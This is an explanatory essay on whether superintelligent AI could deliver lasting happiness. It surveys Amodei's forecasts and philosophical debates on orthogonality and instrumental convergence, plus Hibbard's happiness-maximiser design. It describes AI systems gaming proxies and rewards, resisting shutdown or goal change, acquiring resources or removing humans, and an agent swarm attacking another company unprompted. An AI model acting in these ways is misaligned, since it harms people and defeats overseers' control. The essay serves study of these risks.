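# Whether superintelligent machines could deliver endless happiness

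## The claim that superintelligence would bring lasting happiness

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. None exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one in software. Writers have argued for decades about what would happen if one were built, and much of that argument concerns disaster. Many people have also long hoped that such a machine would cure what makes people miserable, give them what they want and keep them happy without end.

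The best argument for this hope starts from the fact that most unhappiness has causes, such as disease, depression, poverty or war. By thinking, experimenting and organising, people have already removed some causes that their ancestors took for fate, such as smallpox. A machine that does all of this far better than people can should remove most of the rest, and sooner. It could then work on the causes of joy, since moods depend on brains and science can learn how brains work. A machine also needs no rest or retirement, so its help would have no obvious end.

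Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written the most detailed recent version of the first half of this argument. In his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he forecast the end of most disease and most mental illness within five to ten years after sufficiently powerful AI arrives. He does not promise endless happiness, and he describes a world in which "everything goes right", though much of the dispute about superintelligence is over whether it would.

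### The terms, and one example

A woman who lives far from her widowed father wants him to be happy, so she puts a household machine in charge of his days. It plans his meals, books his doctor, rings his friends and picks the music. Every evening it asks him to score the day from one to ten, and it chooses whatever it calculates will raise his scores.

This machine is an optimiser, a system that searches for the actions that score highest by some measure or goal. Its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is a high evening score. Keeping the fridge stocked and its own battery charged are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach that score. The daughter's intended outcome is her father's happiness, and the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it.

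Philosophers disagree about what makes a life like the father's go well. Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists only in how good or bad experience feels, while desire theory holds that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theory holds that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not he enjoys or wants them. The three theories would agree about the father on most days, but not all.

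### Seven steps

For a superintelligence to bring lasting happiness, all of the following have to be true:

1. The machine can do it.
2. It aims at doing it.
3. Its target is the right one.
4. Pursuing the target hard does not spoil it.
5. What the machine delivers is good for people.
6. It lasts.
7. It is shared.

Any of these can fail while the other six hold. If the father has a nerve pain that no known treatment relieves, a machine with the right aim still can't relieve it. If a treatment exists, the machine might be able to arrange it tomorrow but not aim to, because the manufacturer built it to sell subscriptions and a man in moderate pain subscribes for longer.

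A machine can also serve the daughter faithfully and have the wrong target. Her father taps nine every evening out of politeness, even when he has been crying, so his score was never a good measure of his mood. A franker man's scores might track his mood very well for a year, as long as a human carer reads them. They become unreliable when an optimiser tries thousands of ways to raise them and discovers that he scores the day higher if asked just after his second whisky. Writers on AI call this over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that what it stood for gets worse.

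Suppose a superintelligent machine makes an old man feel happy each week by sending him letters in the style of his son, who has stopped writing. A hedonist would not object, provided the man never finds out. A desire theorist would, because the man wanted to hear from his son, and so would anyone who counts friendship or knowledge among the objective goods in life. Real letters from the son would answer that objection, but the man's pleasure in them may fade within months, as pleasure in new circumstances often does. If it lasts, it may depend on four phone calls a day that wear his daughter out, or on a machine that his neighbor cannot afford.

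If each of the seven steps has a 90% chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the whole claim has about a 48% chance (0.9 to the seventh power). A defender could reply that the steps are connected. A very capable machine that really did aim at the father's happiness would notice the polite nines and see what was wrong with asking after the whisky, and it would probably see what was wrong with the forged letters too. On this view, the first two steps make most of the others likely, and 90% is too low for those that follow. The reply has some force, but it depends heavily on the machine's aim, and a machine able to make him happy would not necessarily aim to. Whether greater intelligence tends to bring good goals is a separate dispute, and the question of what the machine could do can be considered first.

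### Amodei's case for the ability

Amodei's essay describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and it works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Millions of copies run at once, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is slightly less capable than a superintelligence, which helps the argument because a superintelligence could do whatever the country of geniuses could.

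Amodei does not think such a system would transform the world in days. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when land or machinery is scarce, and he asks how much extra intelligence adds when other things are scarce. He lists five limits. The outside world moves at its own speed, so experiments on cells must wait for the cells to grow. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose among them. Some systems are so chaotic that an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only a little. People add constraints through laws, habits and governments. Physical laws cannot be broken. He expects intelligence to get around many of the other limits over time, though never completely.

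His most careful argument is about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring living things or intervening in them. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries also could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could be used to edit genes. Since many such discoveries do not depend on one another, many capable researchers could pursue them at the same time.

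From this he guesses that powerful AI would speed up discovery at least tenfold and fit fifty to a hundred years of progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. Clinical trials worry him less than one might expect. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes huge studies. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

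The table gives his main predictions for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, with the reservations he attaches to them.

| Area | What Amodei expects | His reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease; 95 per cent or more off cancer deaths and cases; prevention of Alzheimer's; a human lifespan of about 150 years | Some rare cancers may persist; a doubled lifespan may be impossible to confirm within the period |
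| Mental health | Cures for most depression, addiction, schizophrenia and PTSD; help with everyday anger, anxiety and poor focus; more moments of joy, beauty and peace | Conditions that lie in the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy, may be harder |
| Poverty | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries; as a "dream scenario", the developing world grows by 20 per cent a year | Corruption, weak institutions, people who refuse the technology |
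| Meaning and work | People find meaning in relationships and in projects they choose, even where a machine would do better | No clear answer to how people will earn a living in the long run |

The mental-health predictions matter most for a claim about happiness, but they have less support than the predictions about cancer. Amodei guesses that human scientists without AI would learn to cure or prevent most mental illness in the next hundred years, then divides by ten to account for AI. He argues for the tenfold speed-up, but the hundred-year figure is close to a bare guess, and he mentions that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. If scientists without AI needed four hundred years to understand depression, a tenfold speed-up would bring the cure in forty years rather than ten.

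His most ambitious prediction is that moments of revelation, love or meditative peace could make up a larger share of ordinary human life. He bases this on the observation that many people have already known such moments. They are decent evidence that a brain can get into these states, but much weaker evidence of how much of a lifetime it could spend in them.

He hopes that sub-Saharan Africa can reach China's present income level in "5-10 years", but his own figures imply that it would take the full ten. He puts income in the region at about $2,000 a head, which at 20 per cent growth a year would become roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. He presents this as something to work for and says it will not happen by default. He is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy.

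### What he has written since

*Machines of Loving Grace* is a forecast from 2024, when Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Most of his long essays since then have been about danger and policy. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, describes how such AI could seize power, help terrorists or put most people out of work. It also raises a smaller worry that bears directly on happiness, that an AI might watch a person's every move and tell him at each moment what to do and say, giving him a "good" life without freedom or pride of accomplishment. In the same essay, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard.

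In September, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were now helping to build their successors. He also noted that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among firms in democratic countries, then coordination among governments worldwide. There is some outside support for his claim about speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated progress at Anthropic and estimated it at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary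 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In his newest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) supports slowing down and proposes legislation but still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

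Amodei has not lowered his estimate of what AI could do. In the September essay, he still expects it to cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", and he now counts those years from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. But he has become more concerned about control and about the people and companies in charge. He can be more confident than ever in AI's ability and still want to slow down, because a good outcome depends on more than that ability.

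### Doubts about the ability

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch University that had not yet been peer reviewed, questions whether superintelligence could do what is promised. It disagrees with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2024 of fixing the climate and discovering all of physics. It also disputes the proposal to use more energy on AI now on the grounds that superintelligence will repair the climate later.

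The chapter first argues that intelligence does not lie on a single scale. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have very different abilities, which serve each animal well enough where it lives. Calling a machine more intelligent than people therefore means little unless one specifies the ability and the task. The chapter then argues that a machine with every mental capacity at its maximum might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations could take so long that an answer to climate change would come too late. A more limited machine is more likely, but it might lack the capacity that the problem requires.

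This dilemma does not weaken Amodei's argument much, because his country of geniuses could do what good researchers already do, in greater numbers and faster, without having the maximum of any ability. Whether a limited machine would lack some crucial capacity is an empirical question, and the chapter's evidence stops in 2024. The chapter cited surprising failures of the systems of that time and found no good reason to assume that fluency in language would turn into scientific creativity.

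Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, up from a best of just over 166 in October. Also in November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that when Epoch researchers tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from their own jobs, they concluded that AI could "not yet" automate those jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are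 improving rapidly*, add that abilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure.

So the doubt about scientific creativity looks weaker than it did in 2024, at least for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. Medicine is closer to the messy work that Naam has in mind. A proof also needs no cell cultures or volunteers, so Amodei's first limiting factor, the speed of the outside world, hardly affects it. Success in mathematics is some evidence for Amodei's forecast about disease, but less than it may appear.

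The chapter's better argument is that some problems may have no solution for a superintelligent machine to find. Poverty and climate change persist partly because ending them would require a great many people and governments, each acting in their own short-term interest, to behave differently. A solution would have to be effective, morally acceptable to everyone and ready in time, and it is possible that none meets all three conditions.

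Amodei concedes a fair part of this objection by including human constraints on his list. But the objection applies much more to the unhappiness people cause one another than to suffering that starts in the body. If the father's trouble is nerve pain, he can take a treatment once somebody discovers one, and Amodei points out that new medicines, unlike many other inventions, generally do reach use once developed. If the trouble is that his son does not write, there is no treatment to discover, because the son has to want to write. A very persuasive machine might bring him round, but the daughter would then have to decide whether letters obtained that way are what her father was missing.

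The chapter's one further objection concerns the machine's aims rather than its ability. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the chapter argues that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. A machine that is to solve what people cannot must be free to set goals, gather information and make plans, and that freedom lets it set goals that are bad for people. This argument moves too quickly from instrumental goals to final goals. A chess program chooses all its moves but always plays to win. A machine could likewise choose its instrumental goals with complete freedom and keep the final goal its builders gave it, so Dennett's point needs a further reason to think that freedom over means will extend to ends. Even if the machine kept its builders' goal, the result could still be bad for people if that goal were a bad one.

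## Whether greater intelligence brings good goals with it

Being free to choose its means does not by itself give a machine good or bad goals. Many people expect a mind far beyond ours to choose good goals because of its intelligence. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh expressed this hope in a 2026 opinion piece for Arab News. In his experience, the most intelligent people are often among the kindest and most peaceful, because they see that cruelty harms others and eventually themselves. He suggests that a much greater intelligence might therefore discover that violence and domination are self-defeating. He does not claim to know this, and he takes the catastrophic possibilities seriously.

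Rafizadeh says he is not using "intelligence" in the usual sense. If the word already includes seeing other people's point of view and disliking their suffering, the claim that the most intelligent are kind is nearly true by definition, and it leaves out a machine that is brilliant only at science and planning. Clever people who are kind also have human attachments and a human upbringing, which may explain their kindness. Rafizadeh fairly warns against projecting the human appetite for power onto machines, but human kindness is just as easy to project. Cruelty defeats its own purpose mainly for someone who needs other people's help or fears their revenge, and a superintelligence might do neither.

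In the same piece, Rafizadeh describes a different proposal from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern neural networks. Hinton suggests that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it values people as a mother values a child far less capable than she is. This doesn't support the idea that the most intelligent will be the kindest, because if kindness came with intelligence, nobody would need to engineer it. A mother's example does show that a capable mind can care deeply about a much weaker one. But she is devoted to her own baby even though she is more intelligent than all babies, so her care comes from something other than the difference in ability.

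### The orthogonality thesis

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a superintelligence's motives from its intelligence. He accepted that it could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but held that its designers would have to specify its original motives. It might have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel, or it might aim only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal.

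In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence at almost any level "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". The name treats intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, on which nearly every point stands for a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

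The thesis fits a view of motivation that goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. He thought that a belief, even one about what is good, never moves anyone to act unless they also have some desire. On his view, a machine could know everything about the widowed father's loneliness and still do nothing if it didn't want him to be less lonely. Philosophers dispute this, so Bostrom avoids relying on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a very intelligent machine might never form those beliefs. The machine might also work so differently from us that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

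Some goals seem irrational as well as strange. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Bostrom does not take a position on whether this is irrational. The man could still be a superb planner, and a machine's power would come from its skill at planning.

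All this concerns what is possible, and it does not follow that a superintelligence would probably have a bizarre goal. Bostrom notes that people who knew how to build a superintelligence might still find it hard in practice to give it a goal they had chosen. He thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and he says little to support it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that discussion of the thesis slides from possibility to likelihood and so exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. A paper whose abstract appears in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, on the forum LessWrong, goes a little further than possibility and argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad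 range of goals, though this leaves open which goals they will give it.

So the thesis, if true, refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but not the claim that it probably would be.

### Petersen: learning a goal as a way into ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that good goals are more likely than Bostrom allows, relying mostly on claims that Bostrom already accepts. He begins with the difficulty of stating a goal at all. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether to count staples, clips twenty nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at once. Nobody could settle every such question beforehand, so the machine will have to learn what its final goal is.

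Petersen proposes that an agent can learn a final goal by using coherence as its standard, meaning how well all of its beliefs and aims fit together. People seem to learn final goals: when Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, most readers think his goals have improved. But a learner needs some standard for telling a better goal from a worse one. If that standard is itself a goal, then it was the final goal all along, and without any standard the learner just swaps one goal for another without learning anything. Coherence is meant to avoid both problems because it is definite enough to guide a choice but too formal to be a goal in its own right.

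He then argues that coherence has to hold across time, and returns to the man who ignores future Tuesdays. Another philosopher, Sharon Street, worked out how such a person would have to live. Her character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to carry her there. A coherent agent would not have this conflict with itself, because its present goals would fit those of its future selves.

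The idea of a future self is loose for software, because programs can copy themselves and exchange memories. A machine could therefore draw no sharp line between its later self and a descendant that carries on its projects. It would then notice that it is also a descendant of the people who designed it. They wanted paperclips for holding paper together, so it would make useful ones, which requires leaving some people alive to use them. There is no sharp line between the designers' aims and other people's either, so the machine ends up looking for a goal that coheres with everyone's. Petersen thinks this search plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

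Petersen's step from descendants to ancestors is doubtful. A machine has an obvious reason to care whether its descendants keep its goal, since they will carry it out, but it has no such reason to care what its designers wanted. A man can know exactly which career his parents wanted for him and choose another without being incoherent. Petersen could answer that a machine still working out its goal has nothing of its own to set against its designers' wishes, which is a decent answer while the goal is unfinished. But he concedes that the argument fails for a goal simple enough to need no learning, such as making paperclips of one exact alloy, shape and size. The household machine's goal of a high number every evening is about as simple.

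Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because so many claims would all have to be true. That is high enough to cast doubt on a confident forecast of disaster, but low for somebody counting on endless happiness, because in the other 70 per cent of cases good goals would have to come from somewhere else, such as careful design.

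### Müller and Cannon, and two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), question the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. They reconstruct it from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escapes human control needs general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the argument is invalid.

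Müller and Cannon then test the argument using each meaning of intelligence throughout. If intelligence is general, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a mind that exceeds people in nearly everything should be able to do this too. If intelligence is instrumental, the danger is hard to see. A program that plays Go better than anyone alive considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of those thoughts could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

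The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. His paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), discusses four possibilities that Müller and Cannon listed.

| What the machine might do | Häggström's verdict |
|---|---|
| Be unable to reflect on its goals | Impossible, since a superintelligence can do whatever people can |
| Be able to reflect on them, but not do it | An open question, which may depend on its design |
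| Reflect on them, but not revise them | Usually what would happen |
| Revise them, but not act on the new ones | Impossible, since a machine's goals are by definition what it acts towards |

His argument for the third row is the most important. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only criterion for "better" is the number of paperclips, so it compares how many each goal would lead to, and its existing goal nearly always leads to more. Häggström gives an exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

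He treats the Go machine the same way. It could consider the thought that killing all humans is bad. If "bad" means fewer games won, it will judge the thought false. If "bad" means more suffering, it may judge the thought true but carry on playing.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by Helena Ward and Jen Semler in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes a premise of this reply. It argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that changes its goal has not thereby failed to take the means to it. If so, the paperclip maximiser could give up its goal without being irrational. That would weaken Häggström's expectation that it will keep the goal, but it gives little support to the hopeful view, because being free to abandon a goal does not give the machine a reason to adopt a kinder one.

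In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung argues that objections like Müller and Cannon's confuse being able to reason about morality with being motivated by it. Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals but allows for a link between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever published and have no interest in acting on them. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations have a common basis, so an artificial system could hardly have one without the other. Dung's distinction does not quite answer this, because Railton's claim is about how minds are likely to develop. If learning to be moral includes learning to care about morality, a generally intelligent machine might care about it by default.

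Dung's evidence on that point comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it reward. People choose the reward, and the same methods can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game properly, and their skill did not improve their goals. Dung allows that the wide abilities of a superintelligence might come only from certain kinds of reward, and that systems trained in other ways might be different. These possibilities leave a gap in the evidence, because Railton's claim would have to be tested on a much wider range of tasks than scoring points in a game.

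### Why different goals can call for the same means

Suppose then that a superintelligence has a final goal that does not include human happiness. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is about what it would do next. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares pursuing these goals to stopping for fuel, which almost all drivers have to do wherever they are going.

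Bostrom lists five intermediate goals that usually help an agent achieve its final goal: to continue existing, keep that final goal, become more intelligent, get better technology and acquire more resources. A machine that computes digits of pi would have a reason to stay on even if it didn't value its own existence, because it can't compute while it is off. It would also have a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it compute more digits. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources a machine uses. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking didn't sacrifice anything the machine cared about, it would have no reason to stop.

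People use land and energy, and they can switch machines off, so a machine that is indifferent to their happiness could have a reason to remove them even without any ill will. It could also have a reason to treat them very well. If the pi machine depended on people for electricity and repairs, keeping them content might be the best way to get more digits, perhaps for decades. Bostrom warns that it would stop treating them well as soon as it expected to get more digits without them.

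He qualifies the thesis by noting that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort and that rivals of similar strength complicate matters. In two recent papers, philosophers argue that the thesis needs much stronger qualifications.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easily confused: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third implies disaster, and it is much the hardest to establish. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A machine could have several goals too, so slightly wrong values, such as putting a little too much weight on people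 drinking green tea, need not lead it to sacrifice everyone.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every rival. But states are held in check partly by one another's strength, and a superintelligence might have no equal. Thorstad's own example from AI is also rather weak. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused with sensible reasons. That answer is evidence of moral understanding, but what such systems do may matter more than the answers they give, as when the swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking it to.

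Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, probably the best-known attempt to prove convergence mathematically. In a small example, a machine can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in either of two states. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutting down earns the highest reward in two of them and one of the states in the room does in the other four, so a patient machine avoids shutdown in four of the six. The theorem generalises this count to show that, for most ways of rearranging the rewards, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer.

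Thorstad's most telling objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most machines would walk into Dreamland and stay there. Either the danger has an easy cure, or a sensible machine would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, in which case we can't infer much about what it will do from the number of states. He adds that a machine acts on the rewards it has, and we can learn little about those by counting rearranged rewards. Even a machine that avoids being shut down is not necessarily trying to disempower anyone.

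Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts by distinguishing what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because he thinks the money isn't worth what he would have to give up to get it. He then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are assigned at random. Each possible outcome gets a score for how much she wants it, drawn independently and with the same average. Given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

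With three or more acts, a bias can appear. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Sia is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance, because the best of several options is more likely to be one whose value varies widely. An act with one certain outcome is worth a single random score to her, which may be very high or very low. An act with four equally likely outcomes is worth the average of four scores, and the spread of that average is half as wide, because √(4 × (1/4)²) = 1/2.

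Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards acts that leave her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that his results "at best weakly support" the forecast of catastrophe. In a forum discussion of the draft, he explained that more plans begin with an act that opens up choices, which favours such acts, but that these acts also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He could not say which effect would be stronger in a given case.

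Gallow's result about pairs of acts is easy to overinterpret, because many different plans can share a first step. Buying more computers might begin most of Sia's best plans even if no plan is more likely than another to be better. A larger problem is that the result assumes a machine's desires are chosen at random, which no developer sets out to do. Gallow knows this and grants the assumption only to test Bostrom's argument. More computers plainly help a machine with a single open-ended goal, such as computing digits of pi. The case for convergence is therefore fairly good for machines with one open-ended goal and no moral constraints, but much weaker for machines with several goals that limit one another.

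Neither critic gives a reason to expect happiness. Even if they are right and the pi machine leaves humanity alone, it would do nothing about the father's nerve pain.

### What moral realism would settle

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Häggström argues that it would lead a superintelligence to good goals only if two further conditions held. A sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn the moral truths, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. He calls moral realism and these two conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out. He admits that if it held, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail, because he assumed there that a machine can keep a goal like making paperclips after thinking hard about it.

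Philosophers are divided on both moral realism and internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. On Dung's strong version of internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, or at least has a reason to. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

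Even the whole Tall Order would not guarantee that people do well. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality requires everyone to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that followed it might turn all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so people would not survive, even though the machine was acting morally.

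If there are moral truths but knowledge of them does not compel action, a superintelligence could know better than anyone what is good for people and do something else. Dung argues that internalism does not rule this out. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow any of it, but they deny that she is making genuine moral judgements when she uses moral words. On their view, a machine that said "killing is wrong" and then killed everyone would have failed to make a moral judgement, but that would not make it less intelligent or change its plans.

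## The dispute over a machine built to maximise human happiness

If nobody can count on a superintelligence to find a good goal by itself, its builders have to give it one. For anyone who hopes for endless happiness, the natural choice is happiness. In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to give a machine that goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that worked on making superintelligence safe, told him that such a machine would destroy the world. The two argued about it on public mailing lists between 2003 and 2006. Others have since continued the argument, lately about machines that neither man had in mind.

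### Hibbard's design

Hibbard (2001) began *Super-intelligent Machines* by criticising rules such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws for robots, the first of which forbids them to injure people. He expected any such law to be ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in it, as a lawyer might. He preferred to shape the machine's goals. It would learn by reinforcement, as animals do, but its reward would be human happiness instead of food.

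In the design he described, engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then fix the trained recogniser inside a much more intelligent machine, where it works as an innate emotion. The machine gets positive reinforcement for its recent behaviour when the recogniser finds people happy, and negative reinforcement when it finds them unhappy. The machine also learns to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices. These predictions count as reinforcement too, so the machine has a reason to work now for happiness that will come later. Predictions of people's health and wealth could count in the same way.

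In the widowed father's house, a camera and a microphone would replace the evening score. That would be an improvement, since he may politely tap nine while looking miserable. But the recogniser's output, like the score, is a proxy for his happiness.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. Suppose three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, which average 6. If the unhappiest person dies, the average rises to 8.5, so a machine that maximises the average could raise it by letting that person die. Hibbard's model for the machine was a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own. Even a wish for human company could go wrong if people wanted to be alone, so he suggested that the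 machine value being wanted, which would lead it to attract company without forcing itself on anyone.

He revised the design several times. In 2004 he proposed replacing the fixed recogniser with two learning processes that run side by side. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with its judgements. The other learns how to act, and is reinforced when people are happy by the first process's current standard. The definition of happiness could then change as people changed.

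In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) replaced immediate pleasure with long-term life satisfaction. Part of his method was to choose a suitable discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each year of delay. Suppose a drug raises a man's happiness by 10 points today but lowers it by 3 points a year for the next ten years. If each year of delay halves the weight given to a gain or loss, the losses total about 3 points, and the machine gives him the drug. If each year reduces the weight by only 1 per cent, the losses total about 28 points, and the machine withholds it.

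He also wanted the machine to concentrate on the least happy people and to count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would never gain from a death. With the dead man at zero, the three people's average falls from 6 to about 5.7. Taken literally, though, these two rules would leave the machine no reason to help anyone alive after a single death, because the dead would be the unhappiest people. Hibbard noticed that living people whom nothing could console might similarly absorb all of the machine's effort. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) later asked only that unhappiness weigh more than happiness, which avoids both problems. He also specified that the machine should keep relearning how to classify people and emotions, according to the general human consensus.

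### The galaxy of smiling faces

Yudkowsky raised an early form of his objection in May 2003. He argued that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's goal with a euphoria drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins that had the right faces and voices. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard (2003) replied on the same mailing list that this described a reflex, not intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world to predict the results of its actions. Such a model would connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby first values warmth, milk and smiles, and as it learns, these simple values grow into a rich attachment to its mother. Hibbard said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value of this kind for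 him, but that it had never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

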